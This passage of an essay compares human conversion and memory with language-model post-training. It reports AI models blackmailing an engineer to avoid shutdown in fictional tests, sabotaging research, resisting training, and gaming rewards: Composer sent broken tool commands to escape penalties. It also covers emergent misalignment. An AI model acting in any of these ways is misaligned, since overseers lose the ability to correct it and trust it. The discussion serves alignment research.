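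American prisoners in the Korean War are an even closer analogy, because their Chinese captors were trying to change their beliefs. The captors separated them from their officers, controlled their mail, and made them attend lectures and criticize themselves in front of others. Prisoners who cooperated got better treatment. Edgar Schein, a psychologist who interviewed returning prisoners in 1953, found that many had collaborated to some degree but very few had become communists. Twenty-one of the several thousand American captives refused to go home.

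Schein's later book, *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), deals mostly with American civilians in Chinese prisons, where the pressure was more personal and more constant. Cellmates who had already confessed worked on a new prisoner for months, and some prisoners came to believe in their own guilt. Schein divided the process into three stages. In unfreezing, the prisoner loses the supports of his old outlook. In changing, he adopts a new one from the people around him. In refreezing, the new outlook settles in, but only if it fits the rest of his personality and the people who matter to him support it. A released prisoner who went home lost that support almost at once, so on Schein's account we should expect most such changes to fade.

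The camps changed the prisoners' conduct a good deal but their beliefs little. That looks like suppression in a model, and it seems to favor the pessimistic forecast. But returning soldiers knew that the army might prosecute collaborators, so they had a strong reason to play down any sympathy for their captors. The prisoners also differed from volunteers in more than choice. They hated their captors, many resisted deliberately, and release took them back to the surroundings that had formed their old beliefs. If refreezing fails in people mainly because their old surroundings return, the prisoners are weak evidence about a model whose surroundings stay as the developer arranged them after training.

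None of this shows that deciding to change makes the change go deeper. That weakens one objection to using converts as evidence about post-training, but only slightly, because nobody has run the relevant experiment, which would put people through the same long and intense process, some with their consent and some without it.

### How far a model steers its own training

A language model cannot reject its training data. When developers train it on example answers, each gradient step makes those answers more likely, whatever the model would otherwise have written.

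The model's own behavior plays a larger part in reinforcement learning, because a scoring system can reward only answers the model has produced. Earlier dispositions therefore influence what later training can strengthen. Suppose a developer wants a model to admit uncertainty more often, and it currently does so in one answer out of 1,000. A batch of 500 answers has about a 61 percent chance (0.999^500) of containing no such admission, and a batch without one can't reinforce the habit. If the model already admitted uncertainty in one answer out of ten, a batch of that size would contain about 50 examples to reward.

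The model does less than Callard's student, who has a rough idea of what she is trying to hear and uses it to correct herself. The model produces the attempts, but the standard for correcting them is in the scoring system. A better human comparison might be a man who gradually takes on whatever manner gets laughs at the office, without ever having wanted to become that sort of person.

A model that understood its situation could steer its training more deliberately, by producing answers that earn reward while protecting its existing aims. Bostrom had this kind of resistance in mind when he wrote about belated brainwashing. Such a model would resemble a prisoner who gives his captors the confession they want. A model without that understanding neither seeks the change nor resists it, so it resembles neither the volunteer nor the prisoner.

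### The appearance of choice

A model might still respond to choice as a feature of the text. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran the essay experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated statistical topic. The researchers then told it to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge to rate Putin on four questions. In a first study of 150 conversations, the model's ratings moved strongly toward the view it had argued.

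The second study, with 900 conversations, varied the request. Half of the prompts demanded an essay. The other half told GPT-4o that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful. The shifts below are in standard deviations, relative to the unrelated essay.

| Essay written by GPT-4o | Shift when ordered | Shift when told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 2.01 | 2.75 |
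| Against Putin | 1.37 | 1.83 |

The quality of the free-choice essays does not explain the result, which barely changed after controlling for another model's quality ratings of all the essays. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale after choosing the favorable essay than after choosing the hostile one, and the pattern held for essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi. Lehr and colleagues concluded that the model has a functional counterpart of the human sense of self, though they think this is most likely mimicry and do not claim that the model is conscious.

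Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that a model's output depends on all the text in front of it, whoever wrote it. They repeated the first study with an added condition in which the user supplied the essay. The ratings moved toward the essay there too, although GPT-4o had written nothing it might need to justify. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr and colleagues denied treating the model as a person and said that new data invalidated the criticism.

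The criticism works well against the first study but less well against the second, because Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice. They responded to the choice effect with the general point that small changes in a prompt can have large and arbitrary effects on a model. That is true, but the choice effect went in the predicted direction for both essays.

GPT-4o showed an effect of choice that 39 laboratories could not find in people. It may have learned how people are supposed to behave from textbooks and stories, where the effect is well established.

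The persona selection model suggests another explanation. Both an admirer and a critic of Putin would write a favorable essay when ordered to, so the essay is poor evidence of who is writing. An admirer is more likely than a critic to write one by choice, so a freely chosen essay is better evidence that the writer is an admirer. Inoculation prompting fits the same reasoning, since training on insecure code changed a model's character much less when the user had asked for insecure code. The psychologist Daryl Bem gave a similar account of people in his 1967 self-perception theory, which holds that we work out our attitudes partly by observing what we do.

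If this explanation is right, choice can matter in training even though the model chooses nothing, because the effect depends on whether the training text shows the Assistant acting on its own initiative or following an order. The GPT-4o experiments cannot establish this for fine-tuning, because the shifts took place within single conversations and changed no parameters. The inoculation experiments are better evidence because they did involve fine-tuning, but they measured how far a trait spread rather than how long it lasted.

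### Whether reasons can do the work of endorsement

A convert who endorses her new beliefs can usually give reasons for them, and she relies on those reasons in situations nobody prepared her for. Developers can't obtain a model's consent, but they can include reasons in the training data.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15 percent.

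For the next attempt, they added instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values while deciding, then removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved properly in both sets of transcripts, but training on the second set lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

In the most efficient training data, a user faced the dilemma and asked the assistant for advice, and the assistant gave a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. About 3 million tokens of these conversations achieved what had taken roughly 85 million tokens of scenarios that tempted the assistant itself. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The misbehavior rate was about 1 percent when Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, and 19 percent when the researchers left out that step.

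When Anthropic researchers proposed training on documents about a model's specification, they argued that reasons help so much because demonstrations leave open which general rule the model should learn. An assistant that declines to blackmail someone might think blackmail is wrong, or might expect to get caught. Assistants with these two motives behave alike in the example but differently when nobody is watching. A stated reason helps to separate them, though a scheming model could give the same reason.

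Training without demonstrations of the behavior also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. Many of the stories described a character's thinking as well as its actions. In one comparison, a large set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. A company ran all of these tests on its own models, most of them small or middle-sized. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other scenarios might still produce harmful behavior.

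So reasons can carry a value into unfamiliar situations, which is part of what endorsement does for a person. In people, endorsement may also protect a value against pressure. A convert whose family argues with her every Christmas can fall back on her reasons. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from the documents survived later reinforcement learning, but this later training aimed to make the model less harmful, so it pushed in the same direction, as fellow believers would. To test whether reasons also protect a model's values against pressure, researchers could train models further toward the opposite values. The original data would contain reasons for some models and only demonstrations for others.

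It is also uncertain whether the reasons guide the model's decisions. The "reasoning" in these datasets was the assistant's explanation to the user, and a model could learn to give good explanations without relying on them. Both dispatcher models described earlier endorsed their charter when asked, although one had largely stopped following it. The Anthropic results are more encouraging. Models that answered open questions more in line with the constitution also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had learned to do more than recite it.

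But the researchers also found that the models gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and more carefully trained model. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model has not fully attached to the Claude persona. If a woman gave one view of divorce as her church's and a different one as her own, few people would say she had endorsed the church's teaching.

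## Memory of the earlier self

A woman who becomes a Buddhist at thirty can usually remember being a Catholic at twenty-nine. A fine-tuned model can't remember its earlier outlook this way. If remembering an old outlook makes people more or less likely to return to it, then relapse in people and the re-emergence of earlier behavior in models may have different causes.

The word "memory" covers several abilities. The woman may remember an event, such as her last confession. She may also know a fact about an event she doesn't remember, such as the date of her baptism. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving called memory for events episodic and memory for facts semantic. The past can also leave traces that people can't report. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which participants followed a voice in one ear while tone sequences played in the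 other. Later, they couldn't tell the sequences they had heard from new ones, but they liked the old ones better.

### What memory does for a convert

A convert who remembers her old outlook can compare it with the new one and judge whether the change was worth making. A man who has left a militant group may remember that evenings with certain friends always ended in talk of revenge, and so avoid those friends. He can also build a story from his memories about how he changed. Once he has told it to himself and his new companions, he would be embarrassed to contradict it.

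But the same memory also makes the old outlook easier to return to. A former member still knows the arguments and the songs, and remembers how it felt to belong. Some former extremists report that old thoughts still intrude. Memory could therefore make relapse more or less likely, probably depending on the person.

### How people misremember their old attitudes

Memory of past attitudes is less reliable than most people suppose. In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing schoolchildren to achieve racial integration. One or two weeks later, they put the students into groups of three who agreed about busing. A fourth student, secretly working for the experimenters, argued persuasively against the group's view. The opponents of busing became much more moderate, and most of the supporters came to oppose it.

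The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original answers and reminded them that their recall could be checked. Students in a control group recalled their answers accurately. On average, the former supporters of busing recalled having opposed it. The original opponents recalled having been much more favorable to busing than they were, so the former supporters remembered stronger opposition than the original opponents did. According to Nisbett and Wilson, no student reported that the discussion had changed their position.

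Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had found much the same in 1970 with students who wrote essays against their own views. Those whose attitudes had shifted said they had held the new attitude a week earlier. When 39 laboratories later repeated the essay experiment, their results cast doubt on whether free choice causes such shifts, but that is a separate question from how people remember them.

People may remember a former religion better than a former view on busing, however. Jeremy Dean points out in *Our Secret Attitude Changes* that people probably find long-held and emotional attitudes easier to recall. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, similarly stressed how accessible the original attitude and the information behind it are. A woman who converts to Buddhism after thirty years of weekly Mass is unlikely to believe that she was always a Buddhist.

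Converts tend to make the opposite mistake and exaggerate the change. In 1989, the psychologist Michael Ross explained both errors by proposing that people reconstruct a past attitude by starting from their present one and adjusting it for how much they think they are likely to have changed. People who expect to have stayed the same, like the students, recall an old attitude too close to the new one, while those who expect to have changed recall one too far from it. In a 1984 experiment by Michael Conway and Ross, students took a study-skills course that did not improve their grades. Afterwards, they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time.

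A religious group can supply such a theory. David Snow spent a year and a half observing the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement. *The Convert as a Social Type* (Snow and Machalek, 1983) lists rebuilding one's biography among the marks of a convert. One young man recalled that his hippie idea of happiness had left him "totally blind to my actual condition, which was miserable." Snow found exaggerations and inventions in the stories of several converts he knew, though he and Machalek don't think the converts meant to deceive anyone.

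James Beckford, a sociologist who studied Jehovah's Witnesses, argued in 1978 that members' accounts of their conversions follow the movement's own guidelines. The Witnesses tend to describe a gradual conviction reached through study, while members of another church might describe a sudden experience of grace. McKinnon, another sociologist, asks how an account told in the language of the new faith can explain why the person adopted it. He recommends comparing such accounts and considering their audience and purpose.

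Memoirs therefore only weakly support the hopeful argument from deep adult change. A former militant who describes a total transformation may partly be giving the account that his new friends expect. The students in the busing experiment would have misled a researcher in the opposite direction, by reporting no change. To learn how much someone has changed, a researcher needs a record from before the change.

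An inaccurate memory can still affect what a convert does. A man who exaggerates how miserable he was in a movement may be more determined to stay out of it. So the comparison with models depends on whether a model has anything that affects its behavior as such a memory would, accurate or not.

### What training leaves in a model

A gradient step changes the model's parameters without recording which text caused the change, or when. Millions of these changes accumulate in the same parameters, so the model has no record of past training episodes to draw on when a user asks what its training was like.

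Models can sometimes reproduce a passage from their training text word for word. This is no more a memory of an event than knowing a nursery rhyme is a memory of first hearing it. A model may also be able to state facts about its own past, because developers publish descriptions of how they train their models and these can end up in the training text. But the model gets these facts from published text, as any reader would, and it may be able to produce just as many about a competitor's model. Some products save notes between conversations, which gives a model a record of its use but not of its training.

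A model, then, mostly has traces of its past, and these are enough for an old behavior to re-emerge. The model doesn't need to remember the behavior, just as the people who preferred the familiar tones didn't need to remember hearing them. But a model doesn't relapse the way a person does when he thinks fondly of his old comrades and goes looking for them. Relapse rates in people include such cases, which is one reason not to treat those rates as forecasts for models.

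A model that has lost a bad habit through fine-tuning also doesn't remember the situations that used to bring it out. It therefore lacks the early warning of a convert who avoids certain friends because he knows what tempts him.

### What models can report about trained behavior

Models do have some knowledge of the behavior they learn in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky decisions or write insecure code, using examples that never described the behavior. The models could then describe it. For example, a model trained on insecure code described its own code as insecure.

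Fine-tuning can produce this effect by training very few parameters. Developers often leave a model's original parameters unchanged and train only an adapter, a small set of extra ones. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), a single rank-one adapter, the simplest kind, is enough.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions. The models did this better than other models trained on the same data, which suggests that they had some access to themselves that the other models lacked. When the researchers changed a model's behavior, its predictions changed too. This self-knowledge is useful, but it concerns the model's present behavior and doesn't show whether the model could still describe how it behaved before.

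In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) ran the closest experiment to a conversion followed by a return. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made most of the models broadly harmful. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured harmfulness and asked the models to rate themselves on traits such as good or evil and honest or dishonest.

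On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst, the average self-rating across six traits rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the bad training and fell to 0.19 after the good training. Across all the versions tested, models that rated themselves as more harmful tended to be more harmful (a rank correlation of 0.79).

The self-ratings improved more than the behavior did. In the trivia models, the second round of training cut self-rated harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14 but measured harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, since the researchers scored each model on the worst of ten answers to each question. But the original models had scored about 0.07, so the retrained ones were still far from where they began. Most of the shortfall was in the two smaller models. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how complete the repair was.

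Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model might describe itself as misaligned only because doing so is part of the new behavior it learned. The persona selection model would predict this, since an Assistant that had become more malicious would also answer questions about itself in character, even with no memory of the training.

Other evidence suggests that self-descriptions are mostly generic. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 models from six laboratories on nine sets of behavioral tests. For example, it measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the model to predict this for each subject. It then correlated the predictions with the behavior, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

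| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's view of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's view of itself, with its own past results | 0.19 |
| Another model's view of it, with the same past results | 0.28 |
| The model's view of itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's view of AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |

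The models did no better on questions about themselves than on questions about AI agents in general. They also described themselves as less harmful than a typical agent. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves with a flattering bias. This is a little like Ross's account, in which people use a theory to fill in a missing record.

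These results don't contradict the GPT-4.1 experiment. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed greatly in overall harmfulness, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a given model would misbehave. A man may know that he has a bad temper and still be poor at predicting what will set it off. Knowing the situations would help a model avoid its old triggers, but the models Blandfort and Pawar tested predicted them poorly.

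Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models became better at predicting the behavior covered in the training, but the training also changed that behavior. Their self-descriptions were therefore partly out of date, like those of a man who still calls himself shy ten years after he stopped being so. This may be the nearest thing to a memory of an earlier self in any of these experiments, but it is presented as a description of the present.

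All of these questions concern what a model is like now. To test memory directly, researchers would ask the retrained GPT-4.1 how it would have answered before its second round of training, and compare its reply with the earlier version's actual answer. They would also need to ask a model with a different history the same question. If that model did just as well, the reply would reflect general knowledge about AI training and would not show that the retrained model remembered its earlier self.

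### Checkpoints as a record outside the model

Such a test is possible because developers can save an exact copy of a model's parameters, called a checkpoint, at any point in training. They can load it months later and question the model as it was then. Goethals and Reckman knew their students' earlier views only from a questionnaire. With the equivalent of a checkpoint, they could have questioned a student as he or she was two weeks earlier, even about matters the questionnaire didn't cover. A developer who fine-tunes through an adapter doesn't need a separate copy, because removing the adapter restores the earlier model.

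The study of sycophancy in 29 model lineages used checkpoints to show that base models mostly lacked the pattern found in the released versions. No one could have learned this by asking the released models. Blandfort and Pawar's results point the same way, since an outside model made better use of a model's past results than the model itself did.

The developer can therefore do some of what memory does for a convert. If an earlier version of the model gave dangerous advice in certain kinds of conversation, the developer can test every later version on those conversations. These tests are more accurate than a convert's memory, but they cover only the situations somebody chose to test, whereas a convert is wary in every situation he meets. Outsiders can test even less, because companies often keep their checkpoints private.

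Researchers also can't tell from a checkpoint how much of the earlier model survives in the later one. The two may answer every test question differently even though the later model still contains whatever produced the old answers.

### The objection from childhood amnesia

Some people who compare AI training to child development reply that humans don't remember their formation either. Adults recall almost nothing from their first few years, when they learned to speak and formed their first attachments. On this view, a model that can't remember its training is in the same position as a human adult.

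The neuroscientists Cristina Alberini and Alessio Travaglia argued in 2017 that infantile amnesia reflects a critical period in which the brain is still learning how to learn and remember. In experiments by Travaglia, Alberini and colleagues, infant rats seemed to forget a place where they had received a shock, but began to avoid it again after later reminders. An early lesson can evidently persist even when an animal shows no sign of remembering it.

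The objection succeeds for early formation, because if pretraining corresponds to early childhood, a model's inability to recall pretraining is no reason to reject the comparison. The rat results even give the pessimistic argument some support, since a lesson the rats had forgotten came back.

But converts are adults, and they remember their earlier lives. The woman who became a Buddhist has forgotten learning to walk, but she remembers being a Catholic, deciding to leave and what her mother said about it. She probably remembers much of her religious upbringing too, since children go to catechism classes at seven or eight, after the years that childhood amnesia covers. A model remembers neither pretraining nor post-training. The objection therefore removes the difference between people and models only for the earliest stage, which matters least to the conversion argument, and the difference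 remains for post-training.

An adult with severe amnesia would be a closer match for a model in post-training. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. He later practiced tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved steadily over several days, although each day he didn't remember having done it before. Learning to trace a star is very different from adopting a creed, but his case shows that an adult can keep what he has learned without remembering the lessons. A model's lack of such memories therefore doesn't show that post-training is shallow.

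## Gradient steps, human learning and what happens afterwards

Henry Molaison got better at tracing a star because each attempt changed his movements slightly. Fine-tuning is more like that kind of practice than like a decision to live differently. The difference starts with the gradient step and affects what happens to old behavior.

### How a gradient step changes behavior

A number called the loss measures how badly a model has done on a batch of training data. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

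new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The developer sets the learning rate, a small number that keeps any one step from changing the model too much.

When developers train on example answers, the loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with a 50 percent chance adds 0.69 to the loss and a token with a 1 percent chance adds 4.6, so the largest corrections come where the example differs most from what the model would have written. Reward-based training has no example to copy. The model writes several answers, a scoring system rates them, and in a common version the loss for each answer is:

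−(score − average score) × logarithm of the answer's probability

If the average score is 0.5, a gradient step makes an answer that scored 0.8 more likely and an answer that scored 0.2 less likely. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model's answers move away from those of the starting model, which discourages changes to earlier behavior.

An invented model with two parameters instead of billions shows what can go wrong. The parameters are a shared weight and a chat weight, and they set the log-odds that the model swears. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of swearing, so 0 means an even chance. In customer chats (context A), the log-odds are the sum of both weights. In code comments (context B), they equal the shared weight alone. The shared weight starts at 2 and the chat weight at 0, so the model swears 88 percent of the time in both contexts.

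The developer trains the model only on polite chats. Both weights contribute equally to the log-odds in those chats, so they have the same gradient and every step lowers both equally. Once the log-odds in chats have fallen by 6, each weight has fallen by 3.

| | Log-odds before | Chance of swearing before | Log-odds after | Chance of swearing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chats (A) | 2 | 88% | −4 | 2% |
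| Code comments (B) | 2 | 88% | −1 | 27% |

Swearing has almost vanished from the chats, but it still appears in more than a quarter of the code comments. More training on chats does little to reduce it there, because each correction is proportional to the remaining chance of swearing in the chats. With one chat per step and a learning rate of 0.1, that chance falls to 50 percent after about 14 steps and to 2 percent after about 300. Another 300 steps would lower it to just below 1 percent in the chats, but only to about 20 percent in the code comments.

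The change need not be split equally between the weights. If the model's representation of being in a customer chat were three times as strong, the chat weight would account for nine-tenths of the change, and swearing in code comments would fall only from 88 to 80 percent. This may partly explain why inoculation prompting works, since an explicit request for insecure code is a strong cue.

Each gradient step fits the model to the data it is given, and any effect on swearing in code comments is a side effect. No step involves a decision to give up swearing. A man who resolves to stop swearing because his daughter has begun to copy him can apply the resolution at work the next morning, even though nobody there has ever corrected him. He'll probably slip, since people's habits depend on their surroundings too, but he can catch himself because he knows what he is trying to stop.

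The side effects can also be large. Training on insecure code changed how models talked about harming humans, so real models evidently share a good deal between contexts that look unrelated. A developer can't tell how much the contexts share from the training data alone.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which training rewarded behaviour that the developers didn't intend. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' responses. At first the company threw out any example in which the model had sent an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. A broken command therefore never led to a penalty, and the model learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Part of the reward also depended on the code the model wrote, so the model began asking clarifying questions when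 an edit looked risky. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if the team hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

### Practice, instruction and consolidation

Practice is the part of human learning most like gradient descent, while instruction can change many beliefs at once. A woman who learns from an old letter that the founder of her church invented his miracles may revise dozens of beliefs in an afternoon, including what she thinks happened when she prayed. A model can also take account of such a letter if it is in the conversation, but its parameters don't change and the effect ends with the conversation.

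The brain also keeps working on new material after a lesson ends. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes how the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns that overlap little, so one memory doesn't overwrite another, while the neocortex adjusts its connections gradually, much as an artificial network does.

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained why a brain would need both. They taught a small network that already knew facts about plants and animals about the penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but its knowledge of other animals suffered. Mixing the penguin in with the old facts slowed the learning but preserved that knowledge. On their theory, the hippocampus stores a new experience and replays it later, partly during sleep, so that the neocortex can learn it alongside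 older material. This gradual transfer is called consolidation. Molaison kept many old memories after surgery removed much of his hippocampus on both sides, as the theory predicts.

Networks that learn one thing after another, without such mixing, suffer from catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw this in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer it is just as inevitable in large language models.

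This is a difficulty for the pessimistic version of the conversion argument. If new training overwrites old learning, post-training should remove early dispositions more thoroughly than adult experience does in a person, whose brain protects what it has already learned. One reply is that new training mainly overwrites the behavior it directly acts on, as the code comments illustrate.

The other reply is that developers work hard to prevent forgetting. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts their methods into replaying earlier data, limiting changes to important parameters, and adding capacity for new skills. The synthetic persona researchers used replay, mixing old safety examples into the later chemistry training.

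Early learning may therefore last in a model partly because its developers want to keep most of it. They want to keep the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry and remove its bad habits, but a general penalty on change applies to both. If this is an important cause, we can infer less about learning itself from the persistence of early dispositions than is assumed in premise 2 of the conversion argument, because that persistence depends on engineering choices that could change.

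Experiments on memory consolidation mostly concern facts, places and skills, so they don't establish that sleep affects a new creed the way it affects a list of words.

### Drives, and what turns an environment into a lesson

Conversion leaves a person's innate drives in place. A new monk still gets hungry, wants company and minds being laughed at, whatever he now believes about these feelings. His creed gives him new ways to satisfy some drives and reasons to resist others. The same drive can support the conversion or undermine it. If he wants company, he may stay in the monastery while the other monks are kind, but go back to his old friends if the monks turn cold.

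A model in post-training has no comparable fixed source of reward. The developer writes the loss and can replace it completely between stages. Late training could change a model more than it could change a person, because no inborn drive counteracts it. But nothing continues to reward the new behavior after training stops.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, has raised a related objection to the idea of giving an AI a human-like childhood. He argued that an environment becomes training data only when something turns the situations in it into losses or rewards. A rock raised in a loving family would not learn from it. A chess program could explore the same house until it found a board, play against itself for ten years and learn only which positions are good. Children play with each other because they want to, and Byrnes locates the source of that wanting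 in the child's brain rather than in the environment.

The person arguing with Byrnes replied that predicting the next token is already a learning signal, and that programmers would need to add only a light structure around it. Byrnes answered that such a system would learn in which situations other people say they are hungry, whereas a child says she is hungry when she is. I think Byrnes has the better argument.

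[Correction: the last sentence above is in the first person and should be replaced with: "The reply names a signal, so it concedes that somebody has to choose one."]

The objection applies to conversion as well as to childhood. A man who enters a monastery doesn't need a scoring rule, because loneliness, pride and the abbot's disapproval already act as rewards and punishments. A developer who fine-tunes a model on the monastery's library gives it the texts but not those rewards and punishments. Training with a prediction loss teaches the model to continue the texts, while training with a reward could teach it to follow them or to mock them, depending on which outputs score higher.

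### After the change

A convert keeps learning after she converts. A funeral that her new congregation handles well may strengthen her faith, and ten years of jokes from her colleagues may wear it down.

Most language models stop learning when they are deployed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a model, freeze its weights (the parameters), evaluate it and deploy it. Updates come in separate phases, each with its own training and testing. Between updates, refusing a million dangerous requests doesn't make a model any firmer, whereas a person who turns down a thousand drinks gets a lot of practice at refusing. The weights also don't drift while the model is idle, so suppressed behavior can't return merely because time has passed, as some extinguished reactions do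 in people.

A frozen model can still behave differently from month to month, because its users can bring it new situations. If the company in the invented example started using its polite chat model to write code, the swearing would reappear without any change to the parameters.

People keep learning after they change, which makes both their successes and their relapses weaker evidence about fine-tuning. A man who has stayed out of a gang for fifteen years has had fifteen years of practice at staying out, and post-training corresponds only to the beginning of that, so his success is weaker evidence that a short course of training can suffice. Some of the people who went back did so because later experience eroded the change. That can't happen to a model whose weights are fixed, so these relapses are weaker evidence that the effects of training won't last.

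### Memory without learning

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. The two main approaches are letting a model save notes and continuing to change its weights.

Saving notes for a language model doesn't change its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that when an assistant recalls a user's name, it is looking the name up. If a saved document causes harm, someone can delete it, but nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern from the weights as reliably.

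Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that no set of notes could replace the lasting changes that learning makes in a brain, such as those that turn a 15-year-old into an expert of 35. He imagines a model with no training in linear algebra reading a textbook on it, in which every sentence connects concepts the model lacks. A student would slowly change as she studied, until the sentences made sense, but the model's weights would stay the same, so its own notes would be as hard for it to understand as the textbook.

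One commenter replied that a model could write itself better and better explanations, and that training might teach it which ones help. Nobody has tested this, so the dispute is still open.

Byrnes's argument is about new concepts, but a change of values may not require any. A model has already learned from pretraining roughly how a pacifist or a loan shark behaves, so a short saved note could be enough to make it act like one. The agent that played Paul worked this way, and it stopped playing him when the description of him went missing. Notes can therefore change a model's behavior a great deal, but the change is a poor match for conversion because it disappears if the file is lost.

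Saved notes may matter more when a model writes them itself. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani and Arike introduce a series of posts on systems that learn in use. According to one post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a model's reflections on its goals used to be lost at the end of each chat, but a model with memory can save its conclusions and build on them. The post predicts that this will encourage value systematization, Richard Ngo's term for the process of reinterpreting earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo's example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian. Converts do something similar when they work out what a new creed implies for their job or marriage.

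If many copies of a model share a memory, one copy's conclusions could also spread to the rest. This is mostly a forecast, and AI companies have said little about it. According to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos was the only company risk report that explicitly discussed how misalignment might spread during a particular model's deployment.

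### Updating the weights in late 2026

Cursor's Composer is the clearest case of a deployed model whose weights change through use. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens from users' sessions, convert users' responses into rewards, update the model and test it before release. Each cycle takes about five hours. In one comparison, the updated model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

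Other companies now sell this kind of loop. Inc. Russia reported in autumn 2026 that Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, had raised $45 million for a platform that retrains openly available models on feedback from a customer's workplace. Its clients include firms that use models to analyze contracts and value businesses.

Research systems go further in some respects, but their results are narrow:

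- Synapse, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, trains existing models on invented news from the years 2030 to 2035. Inc. Russia reports that a Llama 3.1 model then answered 73.67 percent of questions about the events correctly, against 63.32 percent with one of the best rival methods. The researchers haven't tested it as a system that updates continuously, and it adds facts, not values.
- In a preprint covered by The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters edited some of them directly. The best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Every session began again from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication.
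- Google researchers have proposed a "sleep" phase modeled on consolidation, which DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* describes. The model holds new information in short-term memory while in use. It then stops taking input, moves the information into added parameters and practices on text it has generated itself.

Some people had expected more progress. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning had not yet arrived at scale in frontier models. Companies also have a commercial reason to be cautious, since Gabe Goodhart of IBM notes that customers trust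 static weights because they expect what worked yesterday to work today.

These systems only partly close the gap with people. Composer learns from use, but each update combines sessions from many users, and the company decides what counts as a reward. One programmer's bad afternoon doesn't change the model for her as it changes her. A memory file keeps one user's history but leaves the weights unchanged. In a person, the same experience both adds to a personal history and produces lasting learning, and consolidation connects the two. Google's sleep phase is an attempt to build that connection.

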